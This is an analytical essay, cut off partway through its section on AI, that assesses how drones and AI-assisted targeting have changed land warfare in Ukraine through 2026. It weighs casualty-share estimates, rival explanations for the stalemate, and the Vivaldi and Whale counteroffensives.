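# Drones and AI in Ukraine: has land warfare been transformed?

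## How drones find and kill, and what share of losses they cause

Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 with long columns of armoured vehicles. As of late 2026, the two armies hold a front of about 1,200 km with small, scattered groups of infantry who survive mainly by hiding, and cheap drones do much of the killing. Military analysts disagree about what this means for other wars. Some see a revolution in military affairs, a change in technology, organisation and doctrine large enough to make earlier ways of fighting ineffective. Others think drones fill a gap specific to this war. Neither side has air superiority (enough control of the air to operate there without prohibitive interference), and since late 2023 the fighting has been positional, meaning that neither army can break through and the front moves slowly. Analysts also dispute whether drones caused this stalemate. Both camps tend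 to start from the claim that drones now inflict most of the losses, but the evidence for this widely repeated claim is uneven.

Most of the drones are small. Camera drones, at first ordinary commercial quadcopters such as the Chinese DJI Mavic, watch the ground. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small, cheap attack drone that a pilot steers into the target using the view from its camera. Ordinary FPVs need a radio link, which exposes them to electronic warfare, the jamming or deceiving of radio and satellite-navigation signals. A fibre-optic drone is an FPV that the pilot controls through a thin cable that unspools behind it, so radio jamming cannot stop it. Heavier multirotor bombers drop munitions and return to reload.

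### One attack, and the ways it fails

An attack usually begins when the crew of a camera drone spots something moving, perhaps a truck or two men running between tree lines. The crew shares the video and the position. Ukrainian crews mostly do this through Delta, software that merges drone feeds and other sensor data into one picture of the battlefield. A commander then picks a weapon, which may be artillery, since artillery crews work from the same pictures. If the commander chooses an FPV, its pilot flies to the area, finds the target again through the FPV's camera and steers into it. The camera drone stays overhead to check the damage. If the target is still moving, another FPV follows. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study that draws on 38 interviews, credits drones with 86% of the targeting data available to Ukrainian commanders, so many artillery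 kills also begin with a drone.

Reuters' *Drones dominate Ukraine battlefield four years into fighting* (2026) describes how Andriy Meskov, a Ukrainian drone pilot, ran into a building with two comrades to escape an FPV drone attack. The drone followed them in, bounced off his helmet and exploded near his leg before he could pick up his rifle. Another soldier told Reuters that he once saw 54 drones attack a single target within an hour.

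One target took 54 drones partly because most FPVs fail. Between 60 and 80% of Ukrainian FPVs never reach their target, depending on the sector and the pilot's skill, according to Watling and Reynolds in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, a February 2025 report from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London. Jamming cuts the video or the controls, and pilots misjudge the approach or lose sight of the target.

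Weather also affects how many soldiers drones hit. On 13 November 2026, Russian troops attacked under fog towards Kramatorsk and Sloviansk, and the Ukrainian drone forces' daily count of Russian soldiers hit fell to 437 from 688 the day before, according to *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* (Vivdych, 2026). One foggy day is weak evidence, but it is consistent with analyst Rob Lee's remark to Reuters that tanks still come out in poor weather.

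Defenders also shoot drones down, and shooting down a camera drone can prevent an attack. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reported that Ukrainian crews recorded hits on more than 32,000 Russian reconnaissance and strike drones in 2025. Both armies also hunt each other's pilots, who take longer to replace than the drones do. Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian drone operator quoted in Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* (2026), said that over four months Russia recruited only 16% of the students it wanted as operators.

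Ukraine's official hit count provides a rough check on RUSI's failure rate. According to Molloy, Ukraine used more than 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or at least 2.4 million over the year. It confirmed about 820,000 hits in that time. That is at best about one hit for every three drones used, near the favourable end of RUSI's range. The comparison is loose because some of the drones only carried cameras and a bomber can make several hits before it is lost.

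### How unreliable drones make a kill zone

The kill zone is the belt on both sides of the front where drones are likely to find and strike anything that moves. It depends more on the number of drones than on the quality of each one. If an FPV has a 20 to 40% chance of reaching its target, as RUSI's figures imply, and crews send five at the same truck, the chance that at least one gets through is between 67 and 92%. This assumes that the drones fail independently. Fog or a strong jammer can stop all five at once, which is why attackers wait for bad weather and both sides put so much effort into jamming.

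Euromaidan Press' *Russia's war is getting cheaper* counts about 2,330 Russian FPVs a day in January 2025 and nearly 7,000 a day by February 2026. The later figure averages roughly six a day per kilometre of front, but crews concentrate them where the fighting is. Troops have thinned out in response. An article from the Hoover Institution describes fewer than 200 soldiers holding a typical square kilometre of active front, with 10 to 30 infantrymen on the line at any moment. Vehicles that would once have collected the wounded now stay away, and the chief doctor of a Kharkiv hospital told Reuters that medical evacuation now takes more than three days on average.

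Estimates of the zone's depth vary considerably. *Ukraine's Intermediate-Range Strike Campaign and New Mechanized Attacks* (2026), published in May by the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), a Washington think tank, puts it at 15 to 25 km from the front line. The Hoover article puts it at 20 to 50 km. The gap is partly due to different definitions. ISW defines the zone as the area that small reconnaissance and strike drones saturate, putting any person or vehicle there at elevated risk. In The Washington Times (2026), the head of Brave1, Ukraine's state-backed defence technology cluster, defined it more narrowly as the area where vehicles can no longer operate effectively, and said it was previously about 20 km deep and growing. The Hoover article doesn't define the zone, and says only that massed armour inside it would be suicidal.

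Reports of the kill zone's width can also be ambiguous. *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (Myre, 2026) describes a band 10 to 20 miles (16 to 32 km) wide "on both sides of the front line", which could mean the total width or the width on each side. Soldiers also speak of a "grey zone" between the two sides' positions. In Militarnyi's *The Kill Zone of Modern Warfare*, a Ukrainian sergeant said that this zone had grown within a year from at most 2 km to 5 or 6 km, and to 7 km in places.

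ISW's range seems safer for small drones. George Barros of ISW told The Strategist that Ukraine should try to widen the kill zone to at least 45 to 50 km, which suggests it is not yet that deep. Hoover's upper figure probably includes some intermediate-range strikes, which are drone attacks on supply routes, air defences and headquarters from tens of kilometres to more than 100 km behind the front.

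### From the Bayraktar to the 100-kilometre strike

The celebrated drone of spring 2022 was the Bayraktar TB2, a large Turkish aircraft that fires guided munitions. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French Institute of International Relations (IFRI), credits it with helping to wear down the columns advancing on Kyiv and to retake Snake Island in the Black Sea. It failed once it met dense medium-range air defences, and Ukraine lost almost all its Bayraktars within months, as Meduza's *How drones change everything and nothing* (2025) recounts. Molloy writes that early assessments treated drones as a passing or supplementary tool. That judgement has held up fairly well for large, slow aircraft facing an intact air defence, but it did not account for the Mavics, which were already showing Ukrainian units Russian columns 8 to 10 km away.

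FPVs came into wide use in 2023, and for the next two years the usual explanation was that they made up for Ukraine's shortage of artillery shells. Artillery had inflicted about 80% of casualties at the start of the full-scale war, according to Euromaidan Press. OSW (2025), a Warsaw research centre, describes Kyiv's turn to drones as a way to offset Russia's superior artillery and possibly Ukraine's own shortage of soldiers. Ukrainian factories made more than 2 million FPVs in 2024.

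The view that drones are a substitute for artillery weakened as they did things that shells cannot, such as chasing a man into a building. *Six Key Lessons from Ukraine Drone War*, from the Irregular Warfare Center, a US Defense Department body, describes drones as growing from "ad hoc substitutes for artillery and airpower" into "an entirely new paradigm of warfare". That is a much larger claim, and the effectiveness of drones doesn't establish it, since a substitute can also work well.

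Jamming was the expected defence against FPVs, and through 2023 jammers shrank from truck-mounted systems to sets that one soldier could carry. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming because they are controlled through a cable instead of by radio. Ukraine had experimented with them since 2022 but struggled to produce them at scale, and Russia ramped up production from November 2024. Kostiuk and colleagues overstate the effect when they write that the cable made electronic warfare "obsolete". By their own account it makes a drone heavier, slower and harder to control, and one of Molloy's interviewees says that radio-controlled FPVs are still relevant. Cost also limits the cable's use. The Kyiv Independent reported that the price of a 50 km spool had risen from about $300 to about $2,500 by May 2026. A complete radio-controlled FPV can cost as little as $350.

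Drones then began to threaten supply lines farther behind the front. In 2025 Rubikon, an elite Russian drone organisation, began systematically hitting the roads that supplied Ukrainian front-line units. In spring 2026 Ukraine did the same on a larger scale, using drones such as the US-made Hornet. The Hornet costs around $5,000, has some automated guidance and has struck trucks up to 160 km behind the front. Russian depots and command posts had been 60 to 80 km back, but moved to 100 km or more, according to Putiata, the drone operator who spoke to the Kyiv Independent.

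Analysts do not agree on whether drones amount to a new paradigm, though. Kostiuk and colleagues, who are not sceptics about drones, warn against seeing small drones as a replacement for traditional air power and attribute the drones' spread partly to both sides' weakness in the air. Lee told Reuters that it was too soon to write off tanks.

### Who counted the losses, and how

The standard estimate for equipment losses also comes from RUSI. Watling and Reynolds reported that tactical drones accounted for 60 to 70% of the Russian systems damaged and destroyed in the fighting of late 2024. They had visited five Ukrainian brigades and some assault units in November 2024 and January 2025, and RUSI describes the result as field notes, not an academic study. The figure is an informed estimate from people close to the fighting. Better sampling would not solve the problem of attribution, because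 when a mine or shell disables a vehicle and an FPV drone then burns it, the footage shows a drone kill.

The best-known figure for human casualties is that the share caused by drones rose from under 10% in 2022 to "up to 80%" in 2025. Reuters took it from the IFRI study, which gives "over 70-80%" in the text and more than 70% of front-line casualties in a summary table. The study does not specify whose casualties these are. The paragraph containing the "over 70-80%" figure cites only an interview with one Ukrainian officer, a drone platoon commander. The study cites the same interview for a different claim, that drones lead 70 to 80% of all combat "in selected sectors". A remark about the busiest sectors may have become a figure for the whole war. Other outlets repeat the 80% figure, usually without a count to support it.

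Ukraine uses strike videos to count the losses it inflicts. Crews upload the videos to Delta, Brave1 verifies them, and units earn points that they can exchange for equipment. The Kyiv Post lists 12 points for killing an infantryman, 8 for wounding one, 25 for killing or wounding a drone operator and 40 for destroying a tank. This is better evidence than most armies have ever had about their own fire, but it is bound to favour drones. FPV drones carry cameras that record their attacks, while there is usually no camera on the results of mortar fire or minefields. The points also give crews a reason to film everything, to strike a man who is already down and to read an ambiguous video as a kill. Verification catches some of this, but it cannot add losses that nobody filmed.

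Officials draw several percentages from such data, and they are easy to confuse. The ministry credited drones with 88,898 of 92,475 Russian losses over the winter, or 96%, according to *Drones wiped out nearly 89,000 Russian troops over winter* (Levytska, 2026). *Ukraine says drones responsible for majority of Russian losses during winter operations* (Defence Industry Europe) explains that the remaining losses were from artillery strikes that were also filmed, so the 96% is a share of filmed losses only. In September 2026, Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, said drones accounted for 95% of strikes, rather than losses, according to *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026).

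| Drones' share | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 60–70% | Russian equipment damaged or destroyed, late 2024 | Watling and Reynolds |
| Over 70–80% | Casualties, 2025 | Kostiuk and colleagues |
| Over 80% | Russian targets of every kind, January 2026 | Kyiv Post, quoting Fedorov |
| 96% | Russian troops in video-confirmed losses, winter 2025–26 | Levytska |
| 95% | Battlefield strikes, September 2026 | Thomas, quoting Fedorov |

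### Checking the 80%

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence reported 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, nearly 240,000 of them on personnel "killed or critically wounded" (*"Army of Drones Bonus" program delivers results*). For the same year, the General Staff reported 418,170 Russian casualties from all causes (Euromaidan Press, *Russia lost over 418,000 troops in Ukraine during 2025*). The strikes on personnel equal about 57% of that casualty total.

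The General Staff's total includes all the wounded, whereas the drone count leaves out light wounds and any losses without video. President Zelensky said there were 25,000 losses with video in October 2025 and another 2,000 to 3,000 without (Kizilov, 2025, *Ukrainian drones wiped out record 25,000 Russian troops in October*). If that ratio held all year, drones' share of losses would rise to between 62 and 64%.

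Light wounds could account for the rest of the difference. Euromaidan Press cites a Ukrainian estimate that Russia had 1.3 wounded for every soldier killed in 2025, which would divide the General Staff's total into about 182,000 dead and 236,000 wounded. If half of the wounded were serious cases, about 300,000 Russians were killed or seriously wounded, and the 240,000 casualties attributed to drones would be 80% of that. Both percentages could then be right, with drones causing 57% of all casualties and 80% of the deaths and serious wounds. But nobody has published the number of serious wounds, and one half is an assumption chosen to test whether the figures can fit. Forces News' *Drone kills* reports a British estimate of about 415,000 Russians "killed or gravely injured" in 2025. Taken literally, that wording would rule out this explanation and leave the drones' share of deaths and serious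 wounds at 58%. But the estimate is close to the Ukrainian total, which includes every kind of wound, and this suggests that the British wording is loose.

There is also reason to suspect that the drone count is too high. In a January 2026 speech on the website of the President of Ukraine, Zelensky said 35,000 Russians were killed or badly wounded in December, and Kabachynskyi, in *Ukraine's Drone Strikes Hit Up to 100,000 Russian Troops in Late 2025*, attributes all of them to drones. The General Staff's average for 2025 was about 34,800 casualties a month from all causes, including the lightly wounded. Unless December was far bloodier than average, drones would have had to cause practically every Russian casualty that month, even though guns and mines were still in use. The two counts evidently do not fit together well, so a drone share calculated by dividing one by the other could be far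 too high or too low.

Drones probably cause most Russian casualties, but not by a wide margin. The 57% share would fall below half if about 13% of the 240,000 counted drone casualties were mistaken or counted twice, although including the light wounds and unfilmed hits that the count leaves out would raise it. People who cite the figure of "80%" rarely give the definition it needs. There is no comparable public count of Ukrainian casualties.

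The trend may be more reliable than the share, since the ministry collects the videos in much the same way each month. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between 1 January and 25 October 2026, or about 1,010 a day, compared with roughly 660 a day in 2025. Most of that increase had happened by the start of 2026. Totals for the full months of 2026 range from about 26,000 to 34,000, with no clear rise since March.

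## Did drones stop armies from manoeuvring?

A weapon can cause most of the casualties in a war without stopping armies from moving. Artillery caused most of them in early 2022, yet Russian columns reached the edge of Kyiv within days. To blame the stalemate on drones, one has to show either that armies could move until drones became plentiful, or that they can move again when the enemy can't use its drones. Ukraine's offensives of 2026 come close to testing the second possibility.

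Armies in Ukraine never stopped making small local advances. The dispute is over whether drones prevented operational manoeuvre, which means moving large formations through and behind enemy lines to decide a campaign.

### The rival explanations

Valerii Zaluzhnyi, then Ukraine's commander-in-chief, gave the best-known account in *The Economist* in November 2023. He compared the front to the First World War and said each army could see everything the other did. A force that gathers for an attack therefore comes under fire before it sets off. A Carnegie Endowment paper of April 2026 calls the change a revolution in military affairs. If that is right, even a well-trained army should fail whenever it concentrates within reach of enemy drones, and it should be able to manoeuvre again only where it can blind them.

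Zaluzhnyi did not attribute the lack of manoeuvre to drones alone. His essay listed air superiority, minefields, counter-battery fire, trained reserves and electronic warfare as the problems Ukraine had to solve. Writing for CNN a few months later, he described drones as Ukraine's best way out of positional warfare.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and former Pentagon official, argues for a broader change in warfare. In *Battles of Precise Mass*, a 2024 article in *Foreign Affairs*, he writes that accurate weapons used to be expensive and scarce, but cheap electronics now let even a poor army deploy them in huge numbers. He concedes that armies will still need costly crewed weapons alongside them. His argument is about the price of accurate weapons, so it could be true even if the stalemate had other causes.

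Stephen Biddle of Columbia University, the best-known sceptic, argues that results depend mostly on force employment, meaning how well an army uses dispersion, cover, suppressive fire and combined arms. Combined arms means using infantry, armour, artillery, engineers and air power together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. His article *Back in the Trenches* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023) compares Ukraine with the world wars. Britain lost 98% of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918, and Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year, yet neither army concluded that the tank was obsolete. Advances in Ukraine varied as widely as in those wars. Russia overran a large part of the country in a few weeks of 2022, and Ukraine took back thousands of square kilometres around Kharkiv that September, while other offensives with much the same weapons got almost nowhere.

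Biddle concedes that weapons have become more lethal and that armies have to adapt, but he denies that there has been a sharp break. He expects attackers with similar equipment to get very different results depending on their skill and the depth of the defence. The weakness of his comparison is that it stops in mid-2023, before either side had FPV drones in large numbers.

Stacie Pettyjohn's *Evolution Not Revolution*, a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reaches a conclusion close to Biddle's. She found that drones made it harder to mass troops or surprise the enemy, but that they worked best alongside artillery and had not replaced it. Zaluzhnyi described much the same mechanism. The disagreement over the word "revolution" is partly about how large a change must be to count as one.

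*Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?* (Salinas and LeVay, 2026) argues that drones fill a gap in Ukraine because Russia cannot coordinate its ground forces or win control of the air. Against an army that could do both, drones would be "deadly nuisances". Salinas and LeVay, who a year earlier had presented drones as the leading edge of a military revolution, borrow a comparison from historians of medieval war. Cavalry dominated, on this account, because the Roman state that had once drilled and paid good infantry was gone, and the knights lost when the Swiss produced disciplined infantry again. Salinas and LeVay also point out that no war has yet produced a meeting engagement with drones, in which large forces run into each other before either has dug in.

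Michael Kofman and Dara Massicot of the Carnegie Endowment, along with Rob Lee, treat drones as one part of a defence that also relies on mines, artillery and a thin screen of infantry. The Institute for the Study of War (ISW) describes a similar combination of constant drone surveillance and attack, crewed weapons, artillery and prepared defences in depth, which it calls the "tactical reconnaissance strike complex". ISW thinks this combination makes operational manoeuvre extremely difficult but not impossible. If this explanation is right, an attacker who suppresses the drones should be able to advance, but slowly, because the mines and dug-in infantry remain.

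### The stalemate came before the mass of drones

Ukraine's summer offensive of 2023 suggests that drones were not the original reason armies stopped manoeuvring. Mechanised brigades drove into deep minefields in Zaporizhzhia, under fire from artillery, anti-tank missiles and helicopters, and soon stalled. FPV attack drones were only then coming into wide use. Camera drones did help Russian gunners find the columns, which supports Zaluzhnyi's point about visibility, but it was mainly the mines that held the vehicles in place.

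Russia's failure at Kyiv in 2022 came even earlier. Salinas and LeVay write that units outran their supplies, infantry failed to protect the armour, and nobody changed the plan when the leading vehicles burned. But their explanation is mostly about Russia, so it does not fully explain why Ukraine got stuck too.

Drones became a more important cause of the stalemate after 2023. According to ISW, neither army has been able to mass infantry or heavy equipment within 30 km of the front on the scale needed for a breakthrough. Minefields can't stop troops from massing that far back, and artillery needs overhead surveillance to find them. Drones probably did not start the stalemate, but they extended it well behind the trenches and made it much harder to end.

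### Russia tries infiltration, then supply lines

Russia responded mainly by no longer massing its troops. ISW reports that since 2025 most Russian attacks have begun with one to three infantrymen who slip through the kill zone using cover, cellars and tunnels. They head for an agreed point behind the Ukrainian positions and wait for others. Once enough have gathered, usually about a squad, they attack a strongpoint. The two sides' positions are now so intermingled that in many places there is no continuous front line.

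Infiltration works because drones don't detect everyone and the defending infantry is sparse. The sparse infantry fits Kofman, Lee and Massicot's argument better than it fits a theory about drones alone. Infiltration is a poor way to win a campaign, though, because a handful of men on foot can take a cellar but can't exploit the gap behind it.

Russia's other method was to starve the defenders of supplies. The Rubikon drone unit developed its techniques during the Russian counteroffensive in Kursk in early 2025. The Russian command then applied them around Pokrovsk, cutting the garrison's supply routes while infantry wore down the defenders. The city fell after a 22-month campaign. ISW calls this a kind of slow operational manoeuvre, but that seems to overstate it, because the front near Pokrovsk has hardly moved since.

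Rubikon's advantage also faded. Ukraine was hunting its operators by August 2025, and Rubikon's rapid expansion probably lowered the quality of its recruits. ISW puts the average Russian advance at 9.76 square km a day in January to April 2025 and 2.9 in the same months of 2026, excluding areas where Russian troops had only infiltrated. Counting those areas raises the 2026 figure to about 4.6 a day (for the period up to 21 May), still less than half the pace of a year earlier.

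### Ukraine goes after the drones first

In 2026 Ukraine weakened the Russian defence in stages before sending armoured vehicles forward. It had stepped up attacks on air defences from late 2025, and ISW found visual evidence of at least 107 strikes on Russian air-defence systems and radars between November and May. With fewer air defences in the way, larger drones could fly deeper and hit supply routes. Ukrainian crews also attacked the Russian drone teams, striking 117 launch positions in one 24-hour period in May.

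In March, Ukrainian vehicles near Oleksandrivka, where the Dnipropetrovsk, Donetsk and Zaporizhzhia regions meet, got 19 km behind previously observed Russian positions, the first result of its kind since 2023. A Russian military blogger claimed that Ukraine had put 300 to 400 drones at once into one small sector there, about 20 km deep. Along the whole front, Ukraine's advantage was much smaller, at 1.3 strike drones for every Russian one, according to a Ukrainian presidential official. Ukraine got through because it concentrated its drones in one place, which is a matter of force employment, as Biddle would expect.

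The Oleksandrivka attacks were part of what Ukraine calls Operation Whale. Its commander said that it had retaken about 875 square km and 37 settlements since January, with drones going in before the troops (Rannou 2026, *'We pushed them back'*). Ukraine was also lucky that on 1 February SpaceX cut off Russian forces' access to its Starlink satellite internet, which disrupted their command and made their drone crews' antennas easier to spot. ISW regards this as a catalyst and not the main cause, since the operation had begun by 29 January, but other armies can't plan on their enemy losing a satellite network in the first week.

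### Operation Vivaldi

The operation near Lyman, a rail and road junction in the north of Donetsk region, is a better test because there are so many accounts of it. Two Russian armies had spent 20 months pushing towards the town and had made a bulge in the front. Ukraine's 3rd Army Corps attacked this bulge and kept the operation secret for months, as RFE/RL's *Ukraine's Quiet Counteroffensive* (2026) recounts.

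To prepare for the ground attack, Ukrainian fighters and attack aircraft spent months striking targets behind the Russian front, according to *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026). The corps also received two brigades from Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces. *An Overture to Victory* (Rose, 2026) cites a Russian blogger's report that long-range Hornet drones were attacking river crossings and blocking reinforcements. As supplies ran short, the Russians could no longer get the people, parts and power to fly their own drones.

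The corps says it also wrecked Rubikon's depots and launch sites in the sector and killed experienced operators, until Russia pulled the unit out. This claim comes from Rubikon's enemy, but it has some outside support. *Vivaldi counteroffensive advanced after Ukraine took Russia’s drones out of the fight* (Zoria, 2026) reported that armoured vehicles reached heavy Russian fortifications without coming under drone attack, which ISW read as a sign that Ukraine had the advantage in drones.

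Ground robots did some of the most dangerous work, clearing mines and blowing up bunkers. In July a heavy bomber drone lifted one of the robots into action. But soldiers in armoured trucks had to ride in and hold the ground, as Axe's *Armored assaults aren’t dead* (2026) stresses.

Some troops had no truck and advanced on foot. *Inside Ukraine's secret counteroffensive in heavily fortified Donbas* (Terajima, 2026) describes the attack on Shandryholove, a village of 0.17 square km. The infantry had to cross a minefield and then a river, both covered by Russian drones and artillery. The first group of three barely made it, and two more turned back after setting off mines. Soldiers waded across the river at first, then built a crossing out of logs. They kept moving so that the Russians could not pinpoint them, and some slipped behind the defenders to cut off their escape. A swarm of FPV drones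 hunted one soldier after he had crossed the minefield and the river. The Ukrainians needed more than a month to take the village.

That soldier's experience suggests that the phrase "drone dominance" overstates Ukraine's control. Ukraine had suppressed enough drones in some places and at some times for vehicles to get through, but some drones were still flying. A different soldier, quoted in *Ukraine's Vivaldi operation cleared 85 square kilometers near Lyman* (Mukhina, 2026), thought the hardest task was dislodging dug-in Russians, who could spot an assault group crossing open ground and fight it from a distance.

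### When it began and how much ground it took

NV's *‘First season’ of four. What to know about the Vivaldi counteroffensive* (2026) dates the first phase to May, as does Rose, while Axe puts its start in March. Both dates could be right if the preparatory strikes began in March and the ground attack in May, though none of the three sources gives this explanation. On 24 May, ISW reported Ukrainian armour 2 to 5 km behind previously observed Russian positions near Borova, in the same sector, which fits a ground attack starting in May.

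The territorial figures differ mainly because the corps announced its gains in instalments. NV's *Ukrainian forces have reclaimed over 1,200 square kilometers in 2026* (2026) lists most of them, and UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi Is Back for Season 2* gives the total after the second phase.

| Phase | Square km added | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| First, announced 15 September | 85 | 85 |
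| Second | about 40 | 125 |
| Third, announced 28 September | 51 | 176 |
| Fourth, announced 14 October | 101 | 277 |

So the often-quoted 125 square km is an early total. Axe's figure of 34 square miles (88 square km) is close to the total for the first phase and may come from it, although he applies it to the whole operation. Rose's figure of "up to 250" appeared on 24 September, when the corps had announced much less, and he does not explain the difference.

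The 277 square km includes the first phase, in which the corps described 75 square km as "cleared" and only 10 as "liberated". Russian infiltrators had presumably been moving about on the cleared ground without firmly holding it. Leaving it out reduces the total to 202. All of these figures come from the Ukrainian military, but the main result has support from ISW, which also concluded that Vivaldi had eliminated the Russian bulge north and north-west of Lyman, according to NV's *Russian forces lose initiative across most front sectors amid record October losses* (2026).

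### Which explanations fit

Vivaldi supports Zaluzhnyi's account of what was blocking movement. Ukraine had to suppress the Russian drones before armour could get near the fortifications, and the armour did get near them where the drones were suppressed. Vivaldi does not support the stronger claim that drones have made ground attacks futile.

Kofman, Lee and Massicot's explanation fits best. Even when drones were less of a threat, the mines, the river and the men in bunkers held up the Ukrainians for weeks at a time. The Ukrainians took a month to capture a village smaller than many farms, so drones alone cannot have been stopping them.

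Biddle's argument also holds up fairly well. Between 2025 and 2026, Ukraine's planning changed more abruptly than its weapons. It had begun grouping its brigades into corps, with staffs able to prepare an operation over months. Two long-prepared operations, Whale and Vivaldi, account for about 1,150 of the 1,200 square km that Ukraine says it regained in 2026. But Ukraine also had new drones, most importantly the Hornet, and nobody can separate their effect from that of the better plans.

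The poor-manoeuvre argument is harder to defend. Salinas and LeVay are right that air power and coordination matter, as the months of strikes by crewed aircraft suggest. But they expect a skilled army to overrun drone crews by moving fast, whereas Ukraine had to spend months killing the crews from the air before it could move at all. An enemy that can delay an army for months is more than a nuisance. A much stronger air force might shorten the delay, but neither side has one.

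### Why this is not yet operational manoeuvre

An area of 277 square km equals a square less than 17 km on a side, which would fit inside the kill zone as ISW measures it. Even counting from May, the corps gained under 2 square km a day. Rose writes that Ukraine collapsed the bulge "in just a few weeks", which is hard to reconcile with four phases spread over five months. By his account, the operation encircled parts of two Russian divisions and drove the Russians back across the Zherebets river. It did not send a large force on into their rear. Rose himself presents the operation as a demonstration of how a breakthrough might happen.

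ISW said in May that neither side could yet conduct operational manoeuvre, but that the war was "far from stalemated". Events since then support both claims. By ISW's count, Russia took 139.85 square km in October and lost 167.14. Meduza's *Moscow and Kyiv enter winter locked in a fierce new battle* (2026) reports that Russia's autumn push towards Dobropillia, a town in western Donetsk region, had failed to break through by early December.

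The trackers disagree about which side gained ground in November. ISW gives Russia a net gain of just under 20 square km (reported in Smart and Pfarrer, 2026, *Putin’s Army Gained Just EIGHT Square Miles in November*), while Black Bird Group, which also maps the front, gives it a net loss of 88 square km (reported in Костенко, 2026, *ЗСУ вдалося відвоювати у листопаді 88 км² територій*). The difference is equivalent to a strip about 90 metres deep along the 1,200 km front. Ukraine's own push may also have lost momentum. The analyst's blog Jomini of the West (2026), in *The Ground War Slowed. It Did Not Turn*, recorded no Ukrainian gains in the last week of the month and judged, with low confidence, that Ukraine's ground operations had paused.

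Ukraine has still lost more land than it regained over the whole year. Mykhailo Drapatyi, its commander-in-chief, told reporters on 6 December that Russia had occupied about 1,700 square km in 2026, while Ukraine had taken back 1,200.

### The tank

Predictions that tanks will become obsolete usually rest on footage of burning tanks, which is weak evidence. Biddle's figures show that armies in both world wars lost tanks at very high rates, but they kept using them because tanks were useful. Salinas and LeVay make a similar point about the wrecks outside Kyiv. Anti-tank missiles date back to the Arab–Israeli wars, and the armour they destroyed in 2022 was vulnerable because it attacked without infantry to protect it.

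The argument from history has limits, however. In 1943, tanks could assemble out of sight a few kilometres behind the front and attack together. In Ukraine, a column that tries this will usually encounter drones long before it reaches the enemy's trenches, and Russia's occasional mechanised assaults, some by whole battalions, have not produced a breakthrough. In clear weather, an armoured attack now has almost no chance of success against a defence whose drones are intact.

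Armour still has a role later in the attack, after other weapons have struck. Soldiers still have to go in, because a robot cannot yet hold a village, and they need protection from shell fragments and small drones on the way. In an October 2025 RUSI paper on combined arms in Ukraine, Jack Watling also gives armoured vehicles a role alongside drones and artillery. But the vehicles that Axe credits near Lyman were armoured trucks carrying infantry, so Vivaldi is good evidence that troops still need armoured transport and much weaker evidence that they need tanks. The tank's traditional job was to break through and keep going, which no army in this war has managed since the front settled in late 2023.

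## How much of the fighting is done by AI?

A person chose the target in nearly all of the drone attacks described so far. AI helps sort video, keeps some drones on course when satellite navigation fails, and increasingly steers FPVs through the last few hundred metres. The evidence that software has chosen whom to kill is much weaker than the evidence for these uses, though it is stronger than it was in early 2025.

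The usual baseline is *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) by Kateryna Bondar, a former adviser to the Ukrainian government. Bondar interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers. They wanted to replace soldiers in direct combat with autonomous machines, though nobody had written this down as a strategy. But she found no true autonomy on the battlefield, and only about 10,000 of the roughly 2 million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 had AI guidance.

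Some of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous", which Ukrainian law does not define and soldiers often use for anything unmanned. In December 2024, ground robots and FPVs attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, without any infantry, but people controlled all of them remotely. The US Defense Department calls a weapon autonomous only if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. By that definition, an FPV that steers itself into a truck its pilot has marked is not autonomous. It works more like the Javelin, an anti-tank missile that a soldier locks onto a tank before firing, but costs far less.

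| Job | What the software does | What a person still decides | Use by late 2026 | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting data | Flags video, sounds and messages worth checking | What is there and whether to attack | Routine | Daily military use; developers' figures |
| Navigation without satellites | Works out the drone's position from the ground below | The route and usually the target | Common on long-range drones | Combat strikes; makers' accounts |
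| Target recognition | Marks likely vehicles and people on the screen | Whether the mark is right | Growing | Soldiers' accounts; makers' claims |
| Terminal guidance | Steers the last part of the flight | The target | Dozens of units fly one maker's model | Combat use; hit rates from interviews |
| Coordinating drones | Shares out tasks among several drones | The mission and the targets | Small-scale | Experiments; observation of one Russian drone |
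| Choosing targets | Finds and attacks without approval | Where and when to launch | Rare | Russian wreckage; one engineer's claim |

### Sorting and navigating

Delta, the Ukrainian battle-management system, takes in tens of terabytes of data a day. In 2022 the defence ministry's Avengers team began training software on roadside camera footage to track Russian columns. Those models became much less useful once the Russians left northern Ukraine, and the team had to start again with drone footage. The software now helps rank live video so that analysts don't spend hours watching empty fields. Avengers uses its limited computing power for blurred or high-altitude footage, since people can interpret video from a low-flying Mavic drone well enough. In early 2025 people still did most of the classifying and logging.

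Software handles some other kinds of data better. Zvook, a network of microphones covering about 20,000 square km, detects drones and missiles by sound and usually reports them in Delta within 12 seconds. Griselda transcribes and searches intercepted Russian conversations, and its founder says it cuts the human labour by 99%.

Bondar and Matt Mande have since argued in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* that software which combines sensor data and selects targets should itself count as a weapon. Small Wars Journal's *The drone is not the weapon. The software commanding it is* (2026) summarises their view that such software already selects and engages targets "in the functional sense". Their argument is reasonable, because an officer who sees only the targets that software suggests has given up part of the choice. But Delta, as Bondar described it in 2025, would not meet their definition, because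 people still identified most of the targets.

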